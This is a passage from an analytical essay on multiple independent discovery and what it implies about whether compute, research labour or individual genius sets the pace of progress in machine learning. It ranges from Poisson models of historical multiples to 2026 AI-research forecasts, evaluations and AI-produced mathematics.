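Huang's count is therefore probably too low and Spiro's too high, and neither gives a usable rate for machine learning. Even a more accurate count of simultaneous papers would not directly show how much later an idea would have arrived without its discoverers, because machine-learning researchers publish quickly. Suppose an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, and its discoverers post a preprint three months after having it. The chance that another group finds it within those three months is only 2.6 percent. Nearly all such ideas would be recorded as singletons, although half of them would have been found within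 seven years without their original discoverers.

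## What the cases have in common and what they can prove

We have no reliable estimate of how often machine learning researchers independently make the same discovery, so the argument about when ideas arrive still rests mostly on well-known cases. The table compares six of them.

| Case | Time between discoveries | Independence | Shared inputs | Large compute needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | over 20 years in all, about three for the groups of the 1980s | strong between fields, probable in the 1980s | digital computers, calculus | no |
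| Attention | seven weeks | uncertain, since both groups could use Graves's earlier model | neural translation, graphics cards | only to show its value |
| Residual connections | three months, or seven for ResNet | good for the first two groups, unclear for ResNet | LSTM, graphics cards, ImageNet | only to show its value |
| Generative models | 27 days, 1 day and 29 days | good, though some members of different groups had worked together | recent papers, software that computes gradients | no |
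| Scaling laws | 24 years, then four months | good, though the later two groups both started from Baidu's study | large datasets, graphics cards | yes, for language models |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over a year for prompts, same day for training | unclear for prompts; both training groups knew about o1 | large language models | yes |

The discoveries closest together in time were not the most independent. DeepSeek and Moonshot published on the same day, but OpenAI had already shown both of them that the method could work. The discoverers of backpropagation had the least contact with one another, and their work spanned more than two decades. Most gaps since 2013 are weeks or months, and the groups usually shared a recent paper or design as well as general knowledge. Only scaling laws and step-by-step reasoning needed large amounts of compute before anyone could see the effect. The Transformer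 is missing from the table because no second group is known to have found it.

### What chance alone would produce

Coincidences like these can happen even if the discoveries were not inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to blindfolded people reaching into an apple tree. By chance, two or three hands will land on some apples and none on others.

Suppose that every idea has many potential discoverers, each with the same small chance of finding it in a given period. The number of discoverers per idea then follows a Poisson distribution. The share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is

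*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!,

where *m* is the average number of discoverers per idea.

A list of multiples leaves out the ideas with one discoverer or none, but the model lets us estimate how many there were. In the model, the ratio of triplets to doublets is *m*/3. Merton's 1961 collection of 264 multiples has 179 doublets and 51 triplets, a ratio of 0.285, so *m* is about 0.85. The share of ideas that nobody found in the period is *e*⁻⁰·⁸⁵, or about 43 percent. There would have been about 1,150 findable ideas, of which about 490 had no discoverer and 420 had one.

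So a world in which almost half of all findable ideas never appear can still produce a long list of multiples. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his papers with summaries, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that the Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in the 1922 list by Ogburn and Thomas. He estimates that more than a third of ideas are never found. In his view, luck plays so large a part that neither the theory of great geniuses nor the theory of social inevitability is tenable.

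The model conflicts with strict inevitability but is compatible with some versions of the input view, because *m* depends on how many people are looking and how well equipped they are. Doubling the number of equally able searchers would raise *m* to 1.7 and reduce the share of unfound ideas from 43 to 18 percent. The inputs would then determine the odds of a discovery, with its exact date left to luck. For the same reason, Merton wanted to know how many teams can work on a problem before another team adds little.

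### Some ideas attract more discoverers than others

The simple Poisson model predicts about 13 multiples with four or more discoverers, but Merton's list has 34. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found this long tail of multiples with many discoverers in four collections: Merton's list, Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified from citations.

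This is probably because ideas differ in how easy they are to find and how many people look for them. If the odds follow an exponential distribution, many ideas have low odds and a few have high ones. Each row of the table below is then a fixed fraction (0.285, to match Merton's ratio) of the row above it, except the last, which combines all the larger multiples.

| Discoverers | Merton's list | Same odds for every idea | Odds that vary |
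|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 490 | 2,205 |
| One | unknown | 419 | 628 |
| Two | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Four or more | 34 | 13 | 20 |

A model with varying odds of discovery fits the larger multiples somewhat better, but it raises the estimated share of ideas that nobody found from 43 to 72 percent. We can't determine from the list which figure is right. Simonton had the same problem with six computer simulations of discovery, which produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples but different numbers of ideas with no discoverer.

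The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had proposed a different correction to the Poisson model. They argued that news of a discovery discourages others from repeating it, which should make large multiples rarer than the model predicts. Simonton replied that the deviation in three lists was small and went the other way. He thinks it calls for only a minor adjustment, while Li and colleagues think it contradicts the model. Simonton's reading seems fair for predicting most of the list, since the excess is only about 21 of Merton's 264 cases. But that excess greatly changes the estimate of unfound ideas.

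Measured rates of independent discovery also fit poorly with a single value of *m*. If 3 percent of discovered ideas had a second discoverer, *m* would be about 0.06, and there would be one triplet for every 50 doublets. Merton's list has more than one triplet for every four doublets. Either a small group of contested ideas produces most multiples, or historians are much more likely to notice an idea with many claimants, and probably both are true.

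Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. The long tail doesn't support this, because for the same numbers of doublets and triplets, it suggests that more ideas went unfound.

Their own collection of multiples is also doubtful. They used the disruption index,

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. They took highly cited papers with a *D* above 0.2 and grouped those that shared the same most-cited reference. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, each reworked a result by Kurt Gödel in 1936 and 1937. That is a good case, but another of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, and Watson and Crick had seen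 Franklin and Gosling's X-ray evidence.

Two papers can build on the same work and solve different problems. In a broader set of high-scoring papers, Li and colleagues found that a paper shared a field with its most-cited reference 62 percent of the time, far above the 1.5 percent expected by chance. The other 38 percent may have borrowed a tool from another field. The index is also fragile, because a single missing citation can move a paper's score from −1 to 1, the whole length of the scale, as Kim and colleagues point out.

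### From a count of rivals to a delay

If multiples don't prove inevitability, they may still help to estimate the counterfactual delay. Imagine a set of ideas in which 20 percent have an independent rival who finishes within six months of the first discoverer. If rivals appear at a constant rate *r*, the share of ideas still without one after *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. For six months this gives

*e*⁻⁰·⁵ʳ = 0.8, so *r* = −ln(0.8)/0.5 ≈ 0.45 per year.

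At a continuous rate of *r* = 0.45 per year, the average wait for the second discoverer is 1/*r*, or about 2.2 years. The chance that a rival appears within a year is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Half the ideas would have a second discoverer within 19 months, and about a tenth would wait more than five years.

So four out of five ideas could look like singletons after six months even though losing the discoverer would cost only about two years on average. This is the best argument for reading a moderate number of near-ties as support for the input view. But the answer is sensitive to the count:

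| Ideas with a rival within six months | Rate per year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.2 years |
| 40% | 1.02 | 1.0 year |

Several biases affect the count. People remember near-ties because they make good stories and start disputes. Kelly's *What Technology Wants* cites an analysis by the economist Adam Jaffe of patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45 percent of them, both sides could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent within a year. These figures fit a constant rate of 1.2 rediscoveries a year almost exactly, which would imply an average delay of ten months. But a dispute requires a second inventor, so the sample leaves out every invention that had no rival, and the ten months measure the gap between rivals rather than how long a typical invention would have waited.

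Publication biases the count the other way, because unfinished rivals stop work when the first paper appears. People who later reach the same result without having read that paper usually can't prove they hadn't read it, and others treat their work as confirmation. If publication hid half the rivals in the example, the true share would be 40 percent and the average delay one year.

Loose definitions inflate the count by treating different ideas as the same. If the count were 20 percent but half the apparent rivals had found something else, the true share would be 10 percent and the delay nearly five years. Nobody knows how large either error is in machine learning, so a count of 20 percent would be compatible with a delay of anywhere from one to five years.

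An average also hides differences between ideas, as it did with the yearly rates. If half the ideas have a 38 percent chance of a rival within six months and the other half have a 2 percent chance, the overall share is still 20 percent, but the average delay is 13 years. If every idea had a 20 percent chance, it would be 2.2 years.

A long delay to one idea also need not delay the whole field as much, if researchers have a tolerable substitute.

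### What a genius adds

Merton argued that a genius is the equivalent of many ordinary scientists, so explaining discoveries by great individuals need not conflict with explaining them by social causes. His evidence is that individual geniuses took part in many multiple discoveries. Someone whose work was beyond everyone else's would rarely share a discovery.

Suppose that an ordinary researcher has a 2 percent chance a year of solving a problem, and that an exceptional researcher, worth ten ordinary ones, solves it. If forty ordinary researchers were also working on it, their combined rate would be about 0.8 solutions a year, so without the exceptional researcher the solution would have come 15 months later on average. With only five others, the average delay would have been ten years. The same researcher is therefore much easier to replace in a crowded field than in one where few others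 are working on the problem.

Simonton's data support part of this account. *What Technology Wants* reports his finding that scientists with longer encyclopedia biographies took part in more multiples. Simonton also compared three explanations for multiples, using data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance fit the data best, followed by the spirit of the times and then genius. Productive scientists may take part in more multiples simply because they make more attempts. Fame also distorts the data, because historians search the notebooks of Cavendish and Gauss for unpublished discoveries but not those of their forgotten colleagues.

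Some machine learning researchers have also taken part in more than one multiple discovery, as Merton's theory predicts. Graves worked on two of the early attention papers and one of the 2015 papers on gated connections between layers, and Hinton worked on both backpropagation and the revival of rectified units. But such people carry ideas from one project to the next, which makes the discoveries less independent.

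Merton argued that one genius is equivalent to many other scientists, but he didn't explain how many others were in a position to make a given discovery. In the 1960s, perhaps almost no one had both the mathematics and the right picture of a neuron for backpropagation. Once deep learning was popular, hundreds of people could have tried adding a layer's input back to its output.

### Whether two discoveries are the same

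*Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that some critics object to the whole approach of explaining science by exchange within a community. They say it neglects creativity, including the education, focus and passion that individuals bring to their work. They also say that some discoveries, examined closely, fit the framework much better than others.

The first complaint doesn't affect the argument about dates, because two highly creative people can still finish in the same month. The second is more serious, because somebody has to decide whether two pieces of work count as one discovery. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted Neptune's position, but they calculated different orbits that happened to be close together in 1846. Newton and Leibniz used different methods in their versions of calculus, and later mathematicians had to reconcile them.

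Even in mathematics, where exact statements should make results easier to compare, independent discoveries often match only loosely. Whitty describes the founding theorem of computational complexity, which Stephen Cook proved in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin in Moscow found a result that was only roughly equivalent. In another case, Anton Kotzig in Bratislava proved a restricted version of a theorem about flows through networks that two Americans had published two years earlier.

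In machine learning, the number of times residual connections were independently discovered also depends on what counts as the same idea. One way to narrow the definition is to ask whether one version could have replaced the other. Highway Networks could train a hundred layers, so they would have covered much of the need for ResNet. The original Memory Networks could not have replaced attention in translation, because they selected a single sentence in a step that backpropagation could not pass through. This test ties "the same idea" to something that matters to a forecaster, although people can still disagree about how good a replacement has to be. It also fits the input view better than requiring identical equations, because a different design can count as arriving on time.

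### The case of general relativity

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the usual example of a discovery that nobody else was close to. His earlier theory, special relativity, is a weaker example because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of its mathematics by 1905, though neither fully accepted Einstein's interpretation. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought somebody else would have found special relativity, but not for at least ten years.

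A longer delay is plausible for general relativity. In 1907 Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann described gravity as the curvature of space and time, and he completed the equations in November 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert reached nearly the same equations within days of him, but not independently, since he had learned the theory's central idea from hearing Einstein lecture that summer.

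How much later general relativity would have arrived without Einstein depends on which step one counts. The final equations were close to a multiple discovery, and without his last month of work the delay would have been tiny. The idea that gravity is curvature has no known second discoverer. Some people think it would otherwise have arrived as late as the 1970s, but that date is little more than hearsay. They argue that a simpler theory, without curved space, could have explained most of the known anomalies, so physicists might have had little reason to look further. But many able people were working on relativity after 1905, and a simpler theory might have led them gradually to curvature.

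Einstein's case also shows that an idea can arrive promptly and still depend on one person. He had the starting idea only two years after special relativity made the question possible to ask, so by the strict form of the input view the discovery was almost on time. Yet without him, the next person might have needed decades to find it. In a single case, a short interval between the feasible date and the discovery date is weak evidence about how long the idea would have been delayed without its discoverer.

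### What would tell the two views apart

Over many ideas, though, discoveries should bunch soon after each idea becomes feasible if inputs largely determine the date. At a constant rate of 0.45 discoveries a year for each idea from that point, somebody would find half of all ideas within 19 months and 89 percent within five years. If the timing depends on rare people or lucky meetings, the intervals between feasibility and discovery should be long and scattered, even for ideas that many people wanted.

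To test fairly how soon ideas are found once they become feasible, somebody would have to set the feasible dates without looking at the discovery dates. The sample must also include ideas that nobody has found yet, because otherwise the recent ideas in it will all have short waits. Suppose ideas take 20 years on average to find, and an undiscovered idea has the same chance of being found each year. Of those that became feasible ten years ago, about 39 percent would have been found by now, after an average wait of only 4.6 years. Someone who looked only at these would think that ideas arrive about four times as fast as they do. This bias may explain part of the contrast between backpropagation's long wait and the short waits of the past decade.

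Independent discoveries can cluster around the time an idea becomes useful, even if it was feasible long before. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the algebra of symmetry, in 1979. According to Whitty, most of it was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. A large classification project was about to make the theorem useful, and mathematicians had little reason to look for it before. Such a pair shows that people respond quickly to a need, but it doesn't show when the idea became feasible, which in this case was over a century earlier. A good test would record both when people could have found the idea and when they first had a use for it.

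The second test is whether multiples become more common as a field grows. If new researchers are as likely to find an idea as existing ones, doubling the number working on each problem doubles the rate of discovery. In the example above, the share of ideas with a rival within six months would rise from 20 to 36 percent, and the average delay would fall from 2.2 years to 1.1. If only a few unusual people can make the important discoveries, and their number does not grow with the field, neither figure should change much.

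Some historical evidence supports the first prediction. *What Technology Wants* reports that multiples have become more frequent in Simonton's cases over the centuries and that the gaps between discoverers have shrunk. The mathematician Frank Harary, quoted by Whitty, thought that independent discovery was probably the rule in graph theory because the field was growing so fast. But faster communication shortens the gaps whether or not ideas become easier to find, because people who would have rediscovered an idea later hear about it and stop. The growing number of multiples is better evidence, since faster communication should reduce that number, but recent periods also have more scientists and better records.

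Growth can also spread researchers across more problems. If a field doubles in size and works on twice as many problems, the average number of people on each problem stays the same, and so can the share of researchers with rivals. The test therefore has to compare problems that attracted different numbers of people, as Hill and Stein did for proteins.

Whitty also suggests that when a proof depends on hundreds of pages of specialized theory, independent proofs become unlikely even as mathematics grows, because the few people who can use that theory tend to know one another and coordinate their work. Very large training runs may have the same effect in AI, since only a few companies can afford them. Fewer multiples there would show only that fewer groups could look for the ideas, not that the ideas had become more dependent on individual insight.

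## Whether compute and research effort set the pace

Two groups that find the same idea in the same month probably had some input in common, but the coincidence doesn't show which one. AI developers have gained compute, researchers and published results at the same time, so any of these could explain a simultaneous discovery. We need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how much compute each idea took to develop and how companies divide their budgets.

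### A model of how ideas are produced

Economists often treat research as a production process with inputs and an output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to an AI company. In slightly simplified notation, the speed at which its algorithms improve is

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*ᵃ*F*(*K*, *L*)ᵇ.

*A* is the quality of the company's algorithms, which represents the stock of past ideas. *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *F* combines *K* and *L* into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

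The exponent *a* determines whether improvements get harder to find. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, a company whose algorithms have become four times as good needs twice the effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

The exponent *b* accounts for wasted effort when many people work at once. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41 percent. Multiples are a reason to expect a low *b*, since the second group to find an idea adds little. In the Poisson model fitted to Merton's list, doubling the number of searchers raises the share of ideas found from 57 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 43 percent. So the more common multiples are, the less extra progress we should expect from adding researchers to the same problems.

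*F* depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on the two inputs,

*F* = (½*K*ˢ + ½*L*ˢ)¹ᐟˢ, where *s* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows how much research effort grows if a company adds labour but no compute.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
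| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research effort, however many researchers are added. At 0.5, for example, adding labour while compute stays fixed can at most double the effort.

Independent discovery provides little evidence about any of these numbers. A doublet shows that enough effort went into one idea for two groups to succeed, but not whether more chips, more people or an earlier paper made the difference. Fitting the model would not settle the argument with the individual view either. The model treats researchers as interchangeable, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge is a simplification, so it assumes much of what the input view claims.

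### The compute that innovations needed

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured one of the inputs directly. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the main stage of training. For each one, he went back to the original paper and added up the compute used in its experiments. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. These are some of his estimates:

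| Innovation | Total operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into pieces) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler layer normalization) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention (computes attention faster) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (spreads training over many chips) | negligible | 50,000 |

Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if nobody could have used more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The result is about the same for a hardware limit of eight H100s, a standard AI chip. The Transformer's inventors used only about 1 percent of the processing power of eight H100s. ZeRO would have needed about six times the hardware limit, although its experiments took very little total computation.

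These figures suggest that compute was not the main obstacle to many of the ideas in today's models. But they cover only published experiments, not the compute used for failed attempts, for earlier work that an idea built on or for later tests on larger models. The list also leaves out reinforcement learning and whatever companies have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so they might still have developed some of the ideas whose published experiments exceeded the limit.

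The compute used to develop an innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys, which grows 1.3-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, 25,000 times as many as the Transformer. Researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more. But if the remaining ideas do need experiments of that size, compute will influence discovery dates more than it did in 2017.

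### A few changes account for most of the gains

Barnett's count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how much each change reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated the total reduction for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

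Gundlach and colleagues first removed innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move from LSTM to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate effects predicts 21.7. Small models had therefore gained far less than Ho's estimate implied.

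The explanation seems to be that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In experiments on networks with up to 29 million parameters, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
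| From LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and model size | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the savings multiply. The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope of either curve would change it considerably. It also compares the Transformer with a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Without the Transformer, researchers would have kept improving the LSTM, so the field would probably have lost less than a factor of 352.

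If the result is roughly right, measured algorithmic progress can be steady even in years when nobody has an important new idea. The Transformer was discovered once, but it saves more compute each time developers train a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with Transformers that use mixture of experts. Relative to an LSTM, these models appear to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year as training budgets grow, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

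It also makes a smooth projection of new ideas much riskier. Suppose that the 3,360-fold saving had come from a hundred equal steps that arrived at random. Another period of the same length would bring about a hundred more, give or take ten, and the saving would usually fall between 1,500-fold and 7,600-fold. If it had come from two equal steps of 58-fold each, the range would be enormous:

| Large steps in the next period | Chance | Saving |
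|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | none |
| One | 27% | 58-fold |
| Two | 27% | 3,360-fold |
| Three | 18% | 195,000-fold |
| Four or more | 14% | at least 11 million-fold |

The average number of steps is the same as before, so the inputs could be setting the odds exactly as in the production model. A forecaster would still have little idea how much progress the next decade would bring. Real progress mixes large and small steps, so it is less erratic than this example but more erratic than a hundred equal steps.

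### Whether researchers can make up for compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from companies' spending. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

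The basic version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much research compute per employee. By this estimate, adding many more researchers could speed up progress considerably even without new data centers.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones. If a company's research compute and its largest training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Counting experiments this way, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

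The estimates are almost as far apart as they could be, and the data don't show which is right. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same in every company and year, so the data contain no real information about what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

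The right value may also depend on the idea. The 2016 method for smoothing random choices worked in networks small enough for almost any laboratory to train, so another researcher would have helped more than another chip. DeepSeek needed a model with tens of billions of parameters to learn that reinforcement learning on checked answers produces long reasoning. For such ideas, a shortage of compute could even lead to multiple independent discoveries, because several groups would have to wait for the same generation of hardware.

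### How forecasters use the input view

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy, using the human brain as one guide. She then projected when lower prices, larger budgets and better algorithms would make that training affordable. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modelled a feedback loop in which AI takes over more and more research tasks and so speeds up its own improvement. Both forecasts estimate how fast algorithms will improve without specifying what the new ideas will be.

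*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar production model with σ equal to 1. It gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. Ten times the cognitive labour would then produce five times the research effort. But the 70 percent figure is for research in general, and a company that trains frontier models may depend more on equipment than a typical laboratory does.

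The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates how much effective compute it would take to automate programming. The preferred method takes the amount by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady pace. A speedup of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

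Three months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent.

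They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

As Lifland and colleagues point out, accelerating overall progress 1.7-fold takes more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With the labour exponent of 0.7 and no change in compute, it would take 2.1 times as much research labour, or 4.6 times as much if duplicated work also reduces *b* to 0.5.

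If METR is right, this is some of the best evidence for the input view, because a new supply of labour has visibly sped up progress. But it covers one company over a short period, and METR's range is wide. The August forecast's failure is also a reason to be cautious about the method. The forecast erred in the direction of slower progress, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why.

Gundlach and colleagues criticize such forecasts, including earlier work by Kokotajlo and by Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, for assuming that efficiency improves smoothly whatever the level of compute. They think long periods of refinement alternate with rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs. Recognizing such a design could be expensive, because it may look worse than the existing one until researchers test it at large scale.

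A forecaster can reply that progress has not depended on architecture alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason, which came after the period they studied, improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. AI systems might also find the new architectures themselves, though this is harder to judge from past trends because until recently people came up with all the ideas.

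### AI systems as researchers

AI adds to research labour only in the tasks it can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology, which lets AI do more research with the same compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters a great deal if every project needs all the tasks. If people have to do a fifth of the work in a ten-week project, it will still take two weeks even if AI does the rest instantly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that experimental compute, training compute or data could run short even if human labour does not.

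*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly measures the role of experimental compute. It tests how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. Each system decides what to try, and a separate AI programmer, the same for every system, runs the experiments. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

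The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In the production model, the compute advantage is like multiplying *K* by 2.3. It also weakens the pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which treats the amount that researchers can learn from a given experiment as fixed. If AI can learn the same amount from fewer or smaller experiments, a shortage of compute is less of an obstacle.

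How fast this ability is improving depends on how one measures it. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have not accelerated and still double about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold because scores often rise slowly with compute, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in compute. But a forecast that extends the efficiency trend will differ greatly from one that extends the score trend.

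TasteVal also supplies the problem, whereas in several of the historical cases the hard part was deciding what to work on. AI seems weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time.

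In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the ideas they proposed and in the papers they cited. This is weak evidence against the input view. If the existing literature largely determined the next ideas, a system that had read it should be able to anticipate many of them. But the models may simply be poor at the task, and an idea that nobody published in 2026 may still be good.

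### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

AI has affected research most dramatically in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

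In an earlier batch, released in October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing.

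Able people had tried and failed for decades to solve many of these problems. So many were then solved within months, after a large increase in effort, that this is strong evidence that effort can determine when a solution arrives. Effort doesn't always succeed, though, since the model produced nothing worth publishing on more than nine in ten of the problems.

Differences between machine learning and mathematics limit the comparison. A proof needs no training runs, and a program can often check it, so mathematics hardly faces the shortage of experimental compute that may hold back AI research. The mathematical problems were also already on a list, but nobody could have found backpropagation by solving Rosenblatt's problem as he stated it, because somebody first had to question his on-off units. The mathematics of 2026 is therefore better evidence about ideas that researchers were already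 looking for, such as a way to train very deep networks, than about ideas whose value nobody had noticed.

Solved problems also do not immediately lead to useful methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he expects some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas in them.

The pace may not last, either. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems, which he compares to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent a new problem, but few have solutions that mathematicians can learn from. In the production model, this corresponds to a low value of *a*, where each advance makes the next one harder to find. Nobody knows whether machine learning has a similar stock of ideas that AI could use up.

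### Different researchers, same model

If many researchers get ideas from the same few AI systems, multiples will become more common and less informative. Suppose one model in five will always suggest a certain idea when asked, and the others never will. Two groups will both get the idea 4 percent of the time if they use unrelated models, and 20 percent of the time if they use the same one. Sharing a model therefore makes doublets five times as common, even though each group's own chance of finding the idea is still 20 percent.

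The two groups might truthfully say they had never been in contact. As with the two reasoning models that followed o1, having two groups make the discovery would limit the delay from losing either one, but not the delay from losing the company whose model they used. However, o1 revealed only that a method worked, while a shared model can supply the method itself.

AI systems trained separately may arrive at similar theories. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to work out laws of motion from data on systems such as pendulums and orbiting bodies. The networks had the same design but started from different random weights, and each could build a theory from 172 mathematical terms. As the data covered more physical systems, the networks tended to settle on similar theories, usually close to one of two standard formulations of mechanics. The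 starting weights still had a strong effect, and sometimes the networks split into groups with different theories. This is a small-scale example of the input view, in which shared evidence leads separate discoverers to the same idea. But the networks' shared design also limited which theories they could produce, and human researchers don't share such limits to the same degree.

A 2026 dispute shows how hard such overlaps may be to explain. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, studied functions of the form

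*f*(*x*) = Σ β*ᵢ* max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x*),

where every β*ᵢ* is positive. This is a network with one hidden layer of rectified units. They found the first method that can learn any such function from bell-curve inputs without the computing time exploding as the number of units or the required accuracy grows. They say they had developed the ideas over more than two years. They used OpenAI's GPT models to improve the presentation, check the proofs and simplify some statements.

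Shortly before Diakonikolas and colleagues posted their paper, a rival paper claimed essentially the same result. They say it described some of the same core techniques and used the same unusual terms, such as "refine" and "prune". They say it also contained some of the same constants, which they had chosen "lazily" and made smaller than necessary. They call this curious and say it forced them to publish before they were satisfied with the text.

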